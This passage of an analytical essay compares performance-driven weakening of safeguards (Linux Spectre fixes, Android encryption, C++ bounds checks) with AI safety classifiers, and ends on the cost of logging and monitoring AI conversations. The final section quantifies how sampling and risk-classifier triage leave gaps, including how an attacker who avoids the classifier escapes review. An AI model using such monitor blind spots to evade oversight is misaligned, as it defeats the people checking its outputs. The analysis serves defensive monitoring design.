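Some of the slowdown was avoidable. One of the three network operations, select, made 31 of the affected jumps each time it ran, and each jump took 30 to 35 cycles. Almost all of these jumps came from three places in the code. The researchers rewrote the code to name the usual destinations directly, so the processor didn't have to guess them. This cut the slowdown of select from 68 to 5.7 percent with no loss of protection, much as Anthropic's redesign reduced the computation its classifiers needed.

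Newer processors removed other slowdowns. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) covers processor designs from 2014 to 2021 and compares eight processors with the default fixes on and off. Behrens's thesis includes that work.

| Type of work | Slowdown from the fixes |
|---|---|
| Constant calls to the kernel | Over 30 percent on older Intel processors, under 3 percent on the latest |
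| Scripts in a web browser | 15 to 25 percent, with little change on newer processors |
| Work inside a virtual machine | Within 3 percent |
| Heavy calculation with few calls to the kernel | Usually within 0.5 percent |

Intel and AMD had built protection against some attacks into their newer chips, but not against those that affect browsers most. One fix made some programs faster. The same set of safeguards can therefore appear to reduce a computer's speed by a third or not at all, depending on which test someone quotes. People who want to remove a safeguard have a reason to quote the largest slowdown.

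### The STIBP dispute of 2018

Many processors let one core run two streams of instructions at once, called simultaneous multithreading, or SMT. The two streams share the component that predicts jumps, so a hostile program in one can cause wrong predictions in the other. STIBP (Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors) is a processor setting meant to prevent this.

*Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) reports that Linux developers turned STIBP on by default while preparing version 4.20 and added it to updates for four older versions. Users soon reported large slowdowns. In practice, the setting stopped the affected processors from guessing where indirect jumps would lead.

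Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, objected on November 18 in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (Torvalds, 2018) that nobody discussing the change had mentioned the slowdown. He wrote that when performance falls by 50 percent on some loads, doubling the time a job takes, "people need to start asking themselves whether it was worth it". He argued that people who really cared about security had already turned SMT off, so the fix did not help them.

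Kosina (2018), who had submitted the patch, replied that benchmark results had been noisy and inconclusive. Kosina considered the threat practical, having seen demonstrations in which one browser tab stole data from another, though not across two streams on one core. Turning SMT off could also slow some work more than STIBP did. Intel had offered no patch or guidance for about a year, so Kosina had written one.

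In response, Torvalds (2018) asked for "actual realistic attacks for normal human users" and said that browsers should deal with hostile scripts. His point about people who had already turned SMT off was sound, but it left out people who needed SMT but still wanted some protection. Asking for realistic attacks also sets a standard that protection against a rare harm may not meet until the harm has occurred.

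The developers removed STIBP from three of the four older versions. The other, 4.18, kept it only because it no longer received updates. For version 4.20, they wrote a 28-patch replacement, which Torvalds had accepted by December 1. It applied STIBP to programs that requested it and to those running under seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the actions a program can take. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* reports that speed returned to normal in the site's own tests. Tom's Hardware's *Preliminary STIBP Fixes Restore Linux 4.20 Performance* describes many of the early results as favourable.

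This case clearly illustrates the third and fourth claims. Developers saw a measured slowdown and weakened a safeguard within days. But they replaced it with a narrower version, and administrators could still turn on the full protection.

The size of a slowdown doesn't by itself determine how quickly developers respond. Ren and colleagues found that a configuration mistake unrelated to security had slowed their tests by 50 percent on average and went uncorrected for more than 11 months. By contrast, developers added STIBP in 4.19.2 and removed it two updates later, in 4.19.4. Phoronix had published benchmarks that linked the slowdown to STIBP, and Kosina complained that "clickbaity" headlines had helped force a decision.

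In response to the dispute, Molnar (2018), another senior kernel developer, called the missing performance figures an oversight and said any patch enabling such a fix would now have to include performance measurements. Molnar did not ask for a matching estimate of the harm the fix would prevent. This is good evidence from outside AI for the second claim, that organisations don't record a safeguard's benefit in the same way as its cost.

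### How the default narrowed again

| Linux version | Programs that get STIBP by default |
|---|---|
| Early test versions of 4.20, and updates such as 4.19.2 | All, if SMT is on |
| Final version of 4.20, late 2018 | Those that ask, and those under seccomp |
| 5.16, January 2022 | Only those that ask |

Arcangeli (2020), in *[PATCH 1/1] x86*, proposed the last of these steps for both STIBP and a fix for a Spectre variant called Speculative Store Bypass. By then researchers had found another flaw, MDS, that let a confined program steal data whenever SMT was on. STIBP had no effect when SMT was off, and Arcangeli called it "window dressing" because it did not stop MDS attacks when SMT was on.

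The argument is reasonable for a single machine, but the protection had become pointless partly because of Linux's own defaults. As Behrens notes, Linux leaves SMT on even for processors vulnerable to MDS, because developers judged the risk acceptable given the speed they would lose by turning it off. Only three of the eight processors in Behrens's comparison needed a fix for MDS, so the argument did not apply to the rest. Arcangeli also relied on other defences, such as placing programs' data at unpredictable addresses in memory.

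Arcangeli also argued that the old default reduced security on rented servers. It slowed virtual machines that had access to the processor's protection settings, so most cloud companies withheld that access. If Arcangeli was right, this default safeguard kept customers from using another Spectre protection that didn't cause the same slowdown.

The patch gives no figures for the speed it would restore. Molnar's rule covered patches that turned a protection on, so it did not apply to this one, which turned protections off. According to the request to include it in version 5.16, posted on the kernel mailing list (LKML (2021)), the patch adds or removes only four lines of code, and the rest is documentation.

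Kees Cook, who submitted the request, wrote in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'* that enough time had passed for system owners to update their defences. There was reason to doubt that they had, as Behrens found that Firefox had not turned its store-bypass protection back on. According to Arcangeli, the developers of OpenJDK, the main software this protection was meant for, had refused to use it. A developer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that an earlier slowdown had disappeared after the change and noted that administrators could still choose the stricter setting.

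Some organisations were more cautious. When a colleague proposed the weaker default for long-term versions of Ubuntu, a widely used edition of Linux, Cascardo refused to rush the change in *NACK* (2022) because nobody had yet checked whether two important Ubuntu programs, snapd and LXD, requested the protection they needed. Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, already applied the store-bypass fix to every program. A contributor to Whonix's *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed* argued for keeping it on despite the slowdown.

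### The Intel graphics decision of 2025

In 2025, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed with Intel to build Intel's Compute Runtime without its Spectre protections. This software lets programs use Intel graphics processors for general calculation. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes a Phoronix report that the change could make such calculations up to 20 percent faster and would probably be ready for Ubuntu 25.10. The kernel's Spectre protections would stay on.

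Canonical's official reason for disabling the protections was that they were redundant. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* quotes Shane McKee, a Canonical engineer, who said that the kernel already dealt with Spectre and that the software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without those fixes. The extra protections therefore "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports that Intel's own ready-made copies of the software already came without them, which gave Canonical further confidence.

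The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision for a different reason. In *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), he argues that these attacks are hard to carry out and rarely yield useful data, and that attackers have much easier methods. His argument would hold even if the kernel's protection had gaps, but not if someone published an easy attack tool. Canonical's argument depends on the kernel, so it would still hold in that case as long as the kernel blocked the tool. Together, the two arguments therefore support the decision better than either would alone.

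Tom's Hardware reports that Canonical itself accepted a small risk of unknown vulnerabilities. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, objected that nobody can judge how hard future attacks will be. LinuxSecurity's *The Security vs. Speed Dilemma* warns that older systems may lack the kernel protection the decision relies on. It also notes that Canonical packages the software differently from Intel, so Intel's experience may not fully apply.

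### When a safeguard is redundant

A second safeguard against the same harm adds protection if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10 attacks in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one attack in 100 gets past both, and removing either check raises that to 10. If both miss the same 10 attacks, removing one makes no difference.

The miss rates are identical in the two cases, so a team can't tell from them whether a check is redundant. It has to run both checks on the same attacks and count those that only one of them stops. Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison and found that their probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes. Canonical argues from how the kernel fixes work, and its statement cites no such test.

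A safeguard is also redundant only while the other one stays in place. Two teams could each drop their own check because the other team has one. The warning in Intel's software reduces this danger because it appears if the kernel protection is missing. An AI company could take a similar precaution when it removes an output filter because its model already refuses harmful requests. It could rerun its attack tests whenever it changes the model, and restore the filter if the new model refuses fewer harmful requests. Google turns off Gemini's adjustable filters by default, citing the model's "inherent safety", and that reason also holds only while the model stays as safe.

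### Who decided, and what followed

| | STIBP, 2018 | Linux 5.16 default | Intel graphics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured the cost | Users and Phoronix, after release | Nobody, in the patch itself | Phoronix reported gains of up to 20 percent |
| Who judged the remaining risk | Kernel developers, with advice from Intel and AMD | Kernel developers | Security teams at Canonical and Intel |
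| Was the decision public? | Yes, including the argument | Yes, including the argument | Yes, but the companies' discussions were private |
| How can a user reverse it? | Change a setting at start-up | Change a setting at start-up | Probably by rebuilding the software |

According to a developer whom Corbet cites, Intel and AMD both advised against turning STIBP on by default, though Intel had apparently not documented this advice. A commenter on Corbet's article blamed the secrecy around the original Spectre work. Some people had known that STIBP slowed systems more than its documentation suggested, but nobody had written this down. Better records of the slowdown might therefore have prevented the mistake without weakening users' existing protections.

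None of these accounts reports an attack that the changes made possible, and LinuxSecurity says there were no known Spectre attacks on graphics processors when Canonical made its decision. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that the changes were safe. These attacks copy data without damaging anything, so the victim may never notice, and an investigator who finds stolen data may not be able to tell how the thief got it. Several years without a reported attack would be likely even if the decision had been a bad one, as in the invented example of a check that prevented a 1 percent monthly risk.

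### How many operators turn the fixes off

There seems to be no public count of how many operators disable these fixes. Kosina guessed in 2018 that people unconcerned about Spectre had probably disabled them already, but offered no data. Torvalds answered that he was talking about normal people who just wanted to get their work done. If he was right that most of them never change such settings, the default matters far more than individual decisions.

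Users can disable the fixes. Ren and colleagues identified 11 changes that had slowed Linux, four of them security measures, and found that users could turn off eight of the 11 through configuration alone. Turning off all 11 made Redis up to 56 percent faster in their tests and two popular web servers about a third faster. One commenter on Schneier's blog had disabled the fixes on computers used to run models, improving performance by up to 30 percent, but had kept them on a laptop used for browsing. The computers running models had no internet access, so the risk was probably small. A useful count of computers with the fixes disabled would therefore have to separate those that run strangers' code from those that don't.

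Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, writes that newer fixes tend to protect better and slow systems less, but that older ones remain the most popular "despite limited security benefits and prohibitive performance penalties". This suggests that teams don't always drop safeguards that slow their systems. Installing a better fix takes work, and the older ones may survive simply because they are already in place.

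Other protections never become standard. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, called the performance overhead of complete protection for virtual machines unacceptable in realistic situations. It proposed address space isolation, a lower-overhead design that limits how much memory an attack can reach. A count of disabled fixes would miss protections that operators never turned on because they were too slow.

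### How far the comparison with AI goes

The processor fixes resemble AI safeguards. The slowdown was visible within days, while the attack they guarded against might never happen. A few developers could change the protection of a huge number of computers by altering a default, as a model provider can for its users. The processor cases are easier to interpret than most evidence about AI, because these fixes never refuse a legitimate request. Complaints about false positives can't explain why developers weakened them, so speed is the most likely reason.

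But the Linux developers had advantages that many AI teams lack. Anyone could download the kernel and time it with and without a fix, and an outside website used such tests to show how much STIBP slowed it down. An outsider can time an AI product as a whole but usually can't switch off one of its checks to see how much time it adds. The processor fixes also had named owners. Kosina could defend the STIBP patch in public, and Cascardo could delay a weaker default until someone had checked the programs it affected. If the engineer who added a safety classifier has left the company, there may be nobody to object when a colleague deletes it.

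The threat was also much better described than those AI classifiers face. Researchers had published the steps of each attack, so developers could say which steps a fix blocked and which other flaws remained open. An AI classifier has to handle requests that nobody has thought of yet, so its owners can't show that another safeguard would catch the same requests just by reasoning about how the two work.

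These differences suggest that AI safeguards are easier to remove quietly than processor fixes. Publicity sped up the removal of STIBP by drawing attention to the slowdown it caused, but it also led to a replacement within two weeks.

The Linux solution of protecting only programs that opt in would work badly for many AI safeguards. The owner of a program that handles passwords has a good reason to opt in, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to turn on a classifier that would block the request. The eventual victims aren't customers, so they can't turn it on either.

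## Phone encryption and memory checks that returned once they were cheap

In 2014, Google promised to encrypt the data on every new Android phone. It relaxed the requirement within months because encryption slowed some phones down, then restored it in stages as encryption became faster. Programs in C++, a language for software that has to run quickly, have traditionally run without safety checks that many other languages make automatically. Google similarly added those checks across its services once they slowed programs very little. Like the processor fixes, these cases are only analogies for AI safeguards.

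### Google's promise and its retreat

Storage encryption scrambles the data on a phone so that a thief can't read it without the key. Android had offered it as an option since version 3.0. In September 2014, Google announced that new devices running version 5.0 (Lollipop) would have it on by default.

An encrypted phone has to scramble everything it saves and unscramble everything it reads. In *Encryption and Storage Performance in Android 5.0 Lollipop*, Chester and Ho (2014) measured how this affected the Nexus 6 by comparing its standard software with a version without encryption, supplied by the phone's maker, Motorola. Encryption cut the speed of reading scattered data by 62.9 percent, of writing it by 50.5 percent, and of reading one long stretch by 80.7 percent. Most phone chips at the time had no dedicated circuits for encryption.

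These figures measure storage speed, not how fast the phone feels to its owner. The reviewers had noticed stutter in the Messenger and Calendar apps, and turning encryption off did not cure it. They thought the graphics chip or the memory might be the cause. Storage speed was also easy to mismeasure. On an older phone, a popular test app reported that Android 5.0 had made scattered writes 17 times as fast. The app seems to have relied on a timing function that Android had changed, so Chester and Ho switched to a different test. A reviewer who trusted the app could have missed the slowdown from encryption.

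Google publishes a compatibility document for each version of Android, in which "MUST" marks a requirement for manufacturers and "SHOULD" a recommendation. According to Android's change log, new devices with version 5.0 had to have encryption on out of the box, but the rule in the compatibility document used only "SHOULD", as quoted in Threatpost's *Change to Lollipop Encryption Policy May Not Have Much Effect, Experts Say*. Google kept the weaker wording for version 5.1. It "very strongly" recommended default encryption and told manufacturers that it expected to make this a requirement later.

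In March 2015, Engadget's *Google won't force Android encryption by default* reported that the new Moto E and demonstration units of Samsung's Galaxy S6 came with encryption off. In a statement printed by The Register (2015), Google blamed "performance issues on some Android partner devices" and said that its own new Nexus devices still had encryption on. Google also added a correction to Ludwig's *Lollipop un dulce con envoltorio de kevlar* (2014), an earlier post about Android's security. The Register got the impression at that year's main phone trade show that manufacturers would rather leave encryption off, because speed and battery life sell phones.

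The company itself gave speed as the reason, which is unusually direct evidence for the third and fourth claims, that teams act on what they record and therefore remove or weaken safeguards. It doesn't show that Chester and Ho's results prompted the decision, since Google and the manufacturers presumably ran their own tests. The people who decided also didn't bear the risk, because a slow phone loses its maker sales, while the owner suffers if a thief reads the data.

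Users may have lost less protection than it seems. Experts told Threatpost that default encryption does little for people who don't set a PIN, because anyone who picks up the phone can open it. Chester and Ho made the same point and added that those users still had to put up with the slowdown.

### A speed limit in the rule

In September 2015, *CDD* (Jung, 2015) made default encryption a requirement again for Android 6.0, but only on devices with a secure lock screen and "adequate" speed at AES, the standard encryption method. The published rule, quoted by The Register (2015) that October, set the threshold at AES performance above 50 MiB per second. Devices with little memory could skip encryption.

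The threshold separated phones that were almost identical. Suppose that a phone's storage can deliver 200 MiB per second, and that the phone decrypts one piece of data while it fetches the next. If its processor can decrypt 51 MiB per second, reading slows to that speed, a loss of about 75 percent, and the manufacturer has to turn encryption on. If the processor can decrypt only 49, the loss is about 76 percent, and the manufacturer can leave encryption off. Owners would hardly notice the difference in speed, but if the manufacturer did leave encryption off, a thief could read the slower phone's storage.

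In *Introducing Adiantum*, Crowley and Biggers (2019) write that the exempt devices included smart watches, televisions and entry-level phones sold mainly in developing countries. These devices often used processors without built-in instructions for AES, so encryption would have made apps much slower to open. Crowley and Biggers don't explain why Google set the threshold at 50 rather than 30 or 80.

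The rule's conditions reflected the processing burden of encryption much better than its benefit. The lock screen requirement was related to the benefit, since encryption protects little without a lock screen, but the speed threshold had nothing to do with how sensitive the data was. A cheap phone can hold the same bank messages as an expensive one. An AI company would create a similar divide if it ran a safety classifier only where the check took less than 50 milliseconds. Its users' protection would then depend on the length of their messages or the speed of the nearest server.

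With a limit like this, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reporting a slow result. By version 9, Android's *Full Disk Encryption* required manufacturers to measure AES speed with the fastest technology on the device. That closed one loophole, but a manufacturer could still avoid the requirement by choosing a slower chip. The same document exempted devices that people typically share, such as televisions.

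### A faster cipher for cheap phones

Google had already solved a similar problem for secure web connections in 2014 by choosing an encryption method called ChaCha20. It uses only additions, rotations and a simple logical operation, all of which any processor can do quickly. But the web version doesn't suit phone storage, because it adds a little data to each message, and phones store data in fixed blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, with no room for extra.

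Crowley and Biggers designed Adiantum so that an encrypted block takes up the same space as the original. It first condenses most of the block into a short value, using a fast function and a secret key. It uses that value to start ChaCha, which scrambles the block, and then condenses the result again so that decryption is as secure as encryption. Adiantum uses AES for only 16 bytes per block, so slow AES adds little time.

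On the ARM Cortex-A7, a common low-end processor, Adiantum takes about 10.6 cycles per byte, which makes it about five times as fast as the version of AES used for comparison. A processor running at 1.2 billion cycles per second would encrypt about 108 MiB per second with Adiantum and about 22 MiB per second with AES.

Some of that speed came from a smaller safety margin. ChaCha scrambles data in repeated rounds, and Adiantum uses 12 instead of the usual 20. Crowley and Biggers justify this by noting that researchers broke a 7-round version in 2008 but had found no attack on 8 rounds since. They also prove that Adiantum is secure if its two underlying ciphers are. The team estimated how much margin remained and published its reasoning, which few AI teams that switch to a smaller classifier could do.

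The encryption requirement exempted devices based on their AES speed, so a phone that managed 22 MiB per second with AES remained exempt even if it could manage 108 with Adiantum. At first, Google allowed manufacturers to use Adiantum on exempt devices launching with Android 9 but didn't require it. It then removed the speed limit for Android 10, and Mayrhofer and Xin (2019) announced that the requirement would apply to new phones, tablets, televisions and cars "with no exceptions". Under Android's *Data Storage Encryption*, devices with AES instructions must use AES, and those without them may use Adiantum.

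| Android version | New devices that had to encrypt data by default |
|---|---|
| 5.0, as announced in 2014 | All |
| 5.1, 2015 | None, though Google strongly recommended it |
| 6.0, 2015 | Those with a secure lock screen, AES above 50 MiB per second and enough memory |
| 9 | Those with AES above 50 MiB per second, except shared devices such as televisions |
| 10, 2019 | All |
| 17 | All |

The rule that all devices must use encryption still leaves a gap, because a device only has to meet the encryption rule for the Android version it launched with. A slow phone that launched with version 9 could upgrade to version 10 and remain unencrypted. Android's document for version 17 keeps that exemption.

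### The 10 percent threshold

Researchers have a rule of thumb for how much overhead a security measure can add and still be used. It comes from work on memory corruption, a problem in C and C++ programs. Suppose a program keeps a list of ten numbers and an attacker makes it write to position 15. C++ doesn't traditionally check whether position 15 exists, so the program overwrites whatever is stored there, perhaps the record of who has permission to do what.

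*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) surveyed defences against memory-corruption attacks and concluded that those slowing programs by more than about 10 percent seldom come into wide use. The figure is based on which defences had caught on, not on an experiment that varied the slowdown and kept everything else the same.

The survey also gives a reason to worry about choosing defences by speed. Memory corruption had existed for more than 30 years and researchers had proposed a vast number of solutions, but attackers could still defeat every protection then in use. Those protections may have stopped many attacks, but they were evidently not the ones that would have ended the problem.

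### Bounds checks in Google's C++ code

Google has on the order of a billion lines of C++, according to Google (2025), so it can't quickly rewrite everything in a safer language. It uses safer languages for new software where possible and adds protection to the old code. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes one protection, a version of the standard C++ library with bounds checks, which confirm that a position exists before the program reads or writes there. Java, Python, Go and Rust make these checks by default.

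Google turned the checks on in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later made them the default for its server software, including parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube where speed is critical. The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30 percent, about a thirtieth of the 10 percent threshold.

The checks slow programs down so little partly because the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can delete many of them. For example, a program that adds up a list of a million numbers might check before reading each one that its position is within the list. But the program already stops at the end of the list, so the compiler can prove that these checks will never fail and remove them. It keeps the check when the position comes from a customer's request, because it can't predict that number. A team that drops an AI safeguard as redundant rarely has comparable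 proof that the safeguard is unnecessary.

Google reduced the slowdown further by giving the compiler records of how its programs run in practice, to help it decide which parts to speed up. It also found and fixed one unnecessary check, which lowered the average slowdown from 0.35 to 0.30 percent. Compilers have improved as well. In a discussion started by the programmer Carruth, one participant recalled that LLVM, the compiler project behind Google's library, had long lagged behind a rival at working out the possible range of a number. Another credited a newer feature with removing many more bounds checks. Neither gave measurements, but a company that had tested and rejected bounds checks years earlier might have been relying on outdated results.

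The 0.30 percent average leaves out some of the checks that slow code the most. A handful of speed-critical code paths still skip them after a safety review, and a very small number of components remain fully exempt. Google still gives up some protection for speed, but it tracks the exceptions and is trying to reduce them.

Google also describes the total computing bill as substantial. If a company spent $1 billion a year on servers, a 0.30 percent slowdown would cost it about $3 million, which would stand out in a cost report if anyone listed it separately.

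### Making the benefit countable

Google could also count what the checks caught. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones each year. If the checks prevented as many bugs each year at the company in the example, its $3 million would come to $1,500 to $3,000 per bug. Managers can compare that with the cost of an engineer's time, which they can't easily do for a classifier that might prevent one disaster in ten years.

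The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff simulated an attack, and would have stopped an earlier one. Crashes caused by invalid use of memory fell by 30 percent as engineers fixed the bugs. That figure compares the periods before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. A failed check also stops the program, and if Google records such stops as a different kind of error, total crashes may have fallen by less.

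A failed check stops the program, so an old bug that had never caused visible trouble could now bring down a service, much as a fail-closed AI check can. Google therefore introduced the checks slowly, first in tests, then in trial versions of its systems, and finally in live services over several months. The tests exposed hundreds of bugs, so engineers had seen the checks find many problems before the checks could inconvenience users.

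Google had some idea of the benefit even before that. According to its 2025 presentation, automated bug-finding tools had revealed the size of the problem, though they couldn't fix it in so much code. Simulated attacks can similarly show the size of the problem in an AI product before its team decides whether to adopt a safeguard.

A count of bugs found by memory checks is more reliable than a count of blocked AI requests. A program should never read beyond the end of a list, so nearly every failed check reveals a real mistake, whereas some blocked requests are harmless. AI teams can come closest to this reliability by checking what an agent does. If an agent tries to refund $500 for a $50 order, blocking the refund is correct whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary model error. Catching ordinary errors would also save the shop money, so the product team would have its own reason to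 keep the check.

But a safeguard can return without a visible benefit. Encryption leaves no record when a thief gives up on a stolen phone, and Google never estimated in its Android announcements how much data theft encryption would prevent. Encryption came back because it slowed phones less than before and Google had the power to require it.

### Is the threshold a law?

Defences with overhead below 10 percent do not always spread. Bounds checks were acceptable to Google because they added only 0.30 percent, but they did not become standard elsewhere. Similar checks were available in other C++ libraries, yet in 2024 Google was still urging other organisations to turn them on.

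Some safeguards were kept despite large slowdowns. Google left encryption on for its Nexus phones even though it slowed storage by 50 to 80 percent, and Android 6.0's rules could require encryption on phones that lost most of their storage read speed as a result. Whole apps slowed down less than storage did. Linux also adopted a fix for Meltdown that made basic kernel operations 22 percent slower.

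The threshold may be partly a habit. If researchers believe that nobody will adopt a defence with 15 percent overhead, they may abandon it before they find out how to reduce that overhead. Buyers who have heard the same figure may refuse to test it. The defence then goes unused, which appears to confirm the belief. Such a belief can overlook gains from better design. Adiantum, for example, made encryption about five times as fast on the same processor.

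It may also result from which projects researchers study. *Memory Integrity Techniques for Memory Unsafe Languages*, another survey, concentrates on defences that open-source operating systems have already implemented and that major compilers support. That suits engineers who want something they can use, but such a list can't show how overhead affects adoption, because it leaves out most of the defences that weren't adopted. Suppose researchers propose 100 defences, 80 of which add less than 10 percent overhead, and companies adopt a tenth of each group regardless of overhead. They would adopt eight defences with low overhead and two with higher overhead. Someone who saw only those ten would find that 80 percent had low overhead and might conclude that overhead had decided which defences were adopted. Szekeres and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they also consider defences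 that few people use.

Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert argue that many memory defences stop working when the assumptions behind them change. A company might reject such a defence even if it cost nothing.

The 10 percent figure probably describes roughly how much overhead people who chose C or C++ for its speed would accept when the choice was theirs. It is weak evidence about AI companies. Even the fall in the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers is not a test of the figure, because the company had already committed to that protection.

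### What changed besides cost

| | Android encryption | Google's bounds checks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cost | AES instructions in most new devices; a cipher about five times as fast for the rest | Better compilers and an efficient library |
| Other technical changes | Encryption by file instead of by disk | A checked library that outside contributors had built |
| Who could require it | Google, for other companies' devices | Google, for its own software |
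| Evidence of benefit | Little that anyone could count | Bugs, crashes and simulated attacks |
| Who remains unprotected | Owners of some older devices | Users of a few exempt components |

Encryption became less of a nuisance as well as faster between 2014 and 2019. In *Discussion*, Google engineers Lawrence and Halcrow (2015) planned a talk on the drawbacks of encrypting a phone's whole data partition and on Google's move to encrypting files separately. With the newer method, an alarm clock can work after a restart before the owner enters a PIN. Some manufacturers might have accepted encryption for that reason even at the old speed.

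Google could also require encryption from thousands of other companies and bounds checks from its own developers. Manufacturers could not sell a new device as compatible with Android 10 unless it encrypted data, and Google's developers got bounds checks unless their component was exempt. Without that authority, each manufacturer would have compared its phones with faster, unencrypted rivals, and each C++ team would have decided for itself whether to slow down its service.

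For several months in 2019, manufacturers of cheap phones could use Adiantum but didn't have to. Researchers could separate the effect of the faster cipher from that of the requirement by checking the software of slow devices launched with Android 9 in those months. If most came with encryption on, slow encryption had been the main obstacle. If most came without it, manufacturers needed the requirement as well as the faster cipher. Researchers would have to allow for phones that manufacturers had finished designing before Adiantum appeared.

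## Monitoring and logs that cost too much to keep

Monitoring keeps costing money after someone turns it on, unlike storage encryption and bounds checks, which then run automatically. A company has to store records of what its AI product did and have a person or a model read them. The money usually comes from the observability budget, which the FinOps Foundation believes companies often fund last. Safety monitoring therefore competes with the tools that engineers use to find crashes and slow pages.

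### The cost of storing a conversation and of reading it

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations a month, averaging 5,000 tokens each. Each conversation is about 20 kilobytes of text, so a month's logs come to 20 gigabytes. If a logging service charges an illustrative 50 cents per gigabyte, the company pays $10. Some services charge by the record, or span, instead. If each conversation produces ten spans and the service charges 50 cents per thousand, the company pays $5,000 for the same conversations. Only the per-span price gives the company much reason to keep just a sample.

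Reading costs more than storing by the gigabyte. Companies often use a second language model, called a judge, which receives the conversation with written instructions and returns a verdict. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and the verdict 200, and the judge costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. One review then costs

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times \$2 + 200 \times \$8}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0136$$

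Having the judge review every conversation would cost $13,600 a month. Reviewing 5 percent would cost $680 but leave 950,000 conversations unread. A person earning $30 an hour who spent three minutes on each conversation would cost $1.50 per review, about 110 times as much as the judge.

A team can reduce the judge's cost and still have it read everything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half-price processing for work that can wait, which suits a review done after the conversation has ended. At that discount, reading everything would cost $6,800. Reusing the instructions from a cache at a tenth of the input price would save only about 13 percent of the full price, because most of the tokens are in the conversation.

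Few companies publish how much of their AI traffic they review. Tracing tools, however, have documented sampling rates, and a team may adopt a default rate without thinking about safety. By default, AWS's tracing service, X-Ray, records the first request in each second and 5 percent of the rest. At 100 requests a second, that is about 6 percent of traffic. This works well for finding common faults, but if a safety team's judge reads only what the tracing tool has kept, the default also limits how much traffic the judge can review.

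Some tracing tools can select which records to keep after each request finishes, a method called tail sampling. Engineers typically configure them to keep records of errors and unusually slow requests. If a model quickly explains how to make a weapon and no error occurs, these rules would keep the record only by chance.

### The chance of catching harm in a sample

If a team reads a randomly chosen share $s$ of its conversations, and $n$ of them are harmful, the chance that it reads at least one harmful conversation is

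$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

With a random 5 percent sample of conversations, the chance of capturing at least one of $n$ harmful conversations is $1 - 0.95^n$. That chance is 5 percent when there is one harmful conversation, 51 percent when there are 14, and 95 percent when there are 59.

| Share read | Chance of reading a single harmful conversation | Harmful conversations needed for at least a 50 percent chance | Needed for at least a 95 percent chance |
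|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 14 | 59 |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 4 | 14 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 1 | 5 |

A 5 percent sample therefore works well for finding common problems but poorly for finding rare ones. If a faulty update makes 1 percent of a million conversations harmful, the sample will include about 500 of the 10,000 harmful conversations. When the problem is rare, an average of 19 harmful conversations still go unread before the team reads its first. If an attacker needs to succeed only once, the team will probably never read the conversation in which that happens.

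A sample with no harmful conversations can also make a team overconfident. Suppose its judge checks 50,000 of a million conversations and finds no harm. If 59 of the million had been harmful, the chance of finding none would have been just under 5 percent. The team can therefore be fairly confident that there were fewer than about 60 harmful conversations, but not that there were none.

These figures assume that the judge flags every harmful conversation in the sample. If it flags only 80 percent, a 5 percent sample is equivalent to a perfect review of 4 percent. The chance of catching at least one of 14 harmful conversations then falls from 51 to 44 percent, and there must be 74 of them, instead of 59, for that chance to reach 95 percent.

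The formula also holds only if the tool samples each conversation independently. Some teams may prefer to sample 5 percent of users and read everything they write, because this shows how a person's behaviour develops. An attacker who holds 59 harmful conversations from one account then has a 95 percent chance of escaping review altogether, instead of 5 percent. If the tool samples single messages, the judge may see one harmless-looking question from a conversation whose other messages reveal its purpose.

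### Choosing conversations by risk

A team can catch more with the same number of reviews if it reads suspicious conversations first. Suppose a small classifier scores all million conversations and flags 2 percent of them. The judge reads all 20,000 flagged conversations and a random 30,000 of the other 980,000, or about 3 percent. That is still 50,000 conversations, so the judge still costs $680. If the classifier costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation, it adds $100.

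| Method | Chance that the judge reads a given harmful conversation |
|---|---|
| Random 5 percent sample | 5 percent |
| Classifier flags 80 percent of harmful conversations | 81 percent |
| Classifier flags half of them | 52 percent |
| Classifier does no better than chance | 5 percent |
| Attacker knows how to avoid the classifier | 3 percent |

Even a mediocre classifier raises the chance about tenfold, and a useless one does no harm beyond its cost. The method does worse than random sampling only against someone who can avoid the classifier. The classifier misses all of that person's conversations, so their repeated attempts help the team less than readers might infer from the table. If there is an 80 percent chance that the classifier recognises an attacker's method, the team has about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one of 14 conversations that use it. If the classifier missed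 each conversation independently, detection would be almost certain.

The random reviews are still worth paying for because they are the team's only regular evidence of what the classifier misses. But a team looking for savings could easily cut them, since they rarely find anything.

A cascade applies the same idea to live traffic, but its first check examines every exchange. Customers who rent a model can't use a probe for that first check, so they have more reason to rely on sampling.

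### The log that the State Department had paid for

A team that reads only a sample of conversations can still store all of them, and read the rest if it later learns of an attack. A 2023 break-in at Microsoft's email service showed how important stored records can be.

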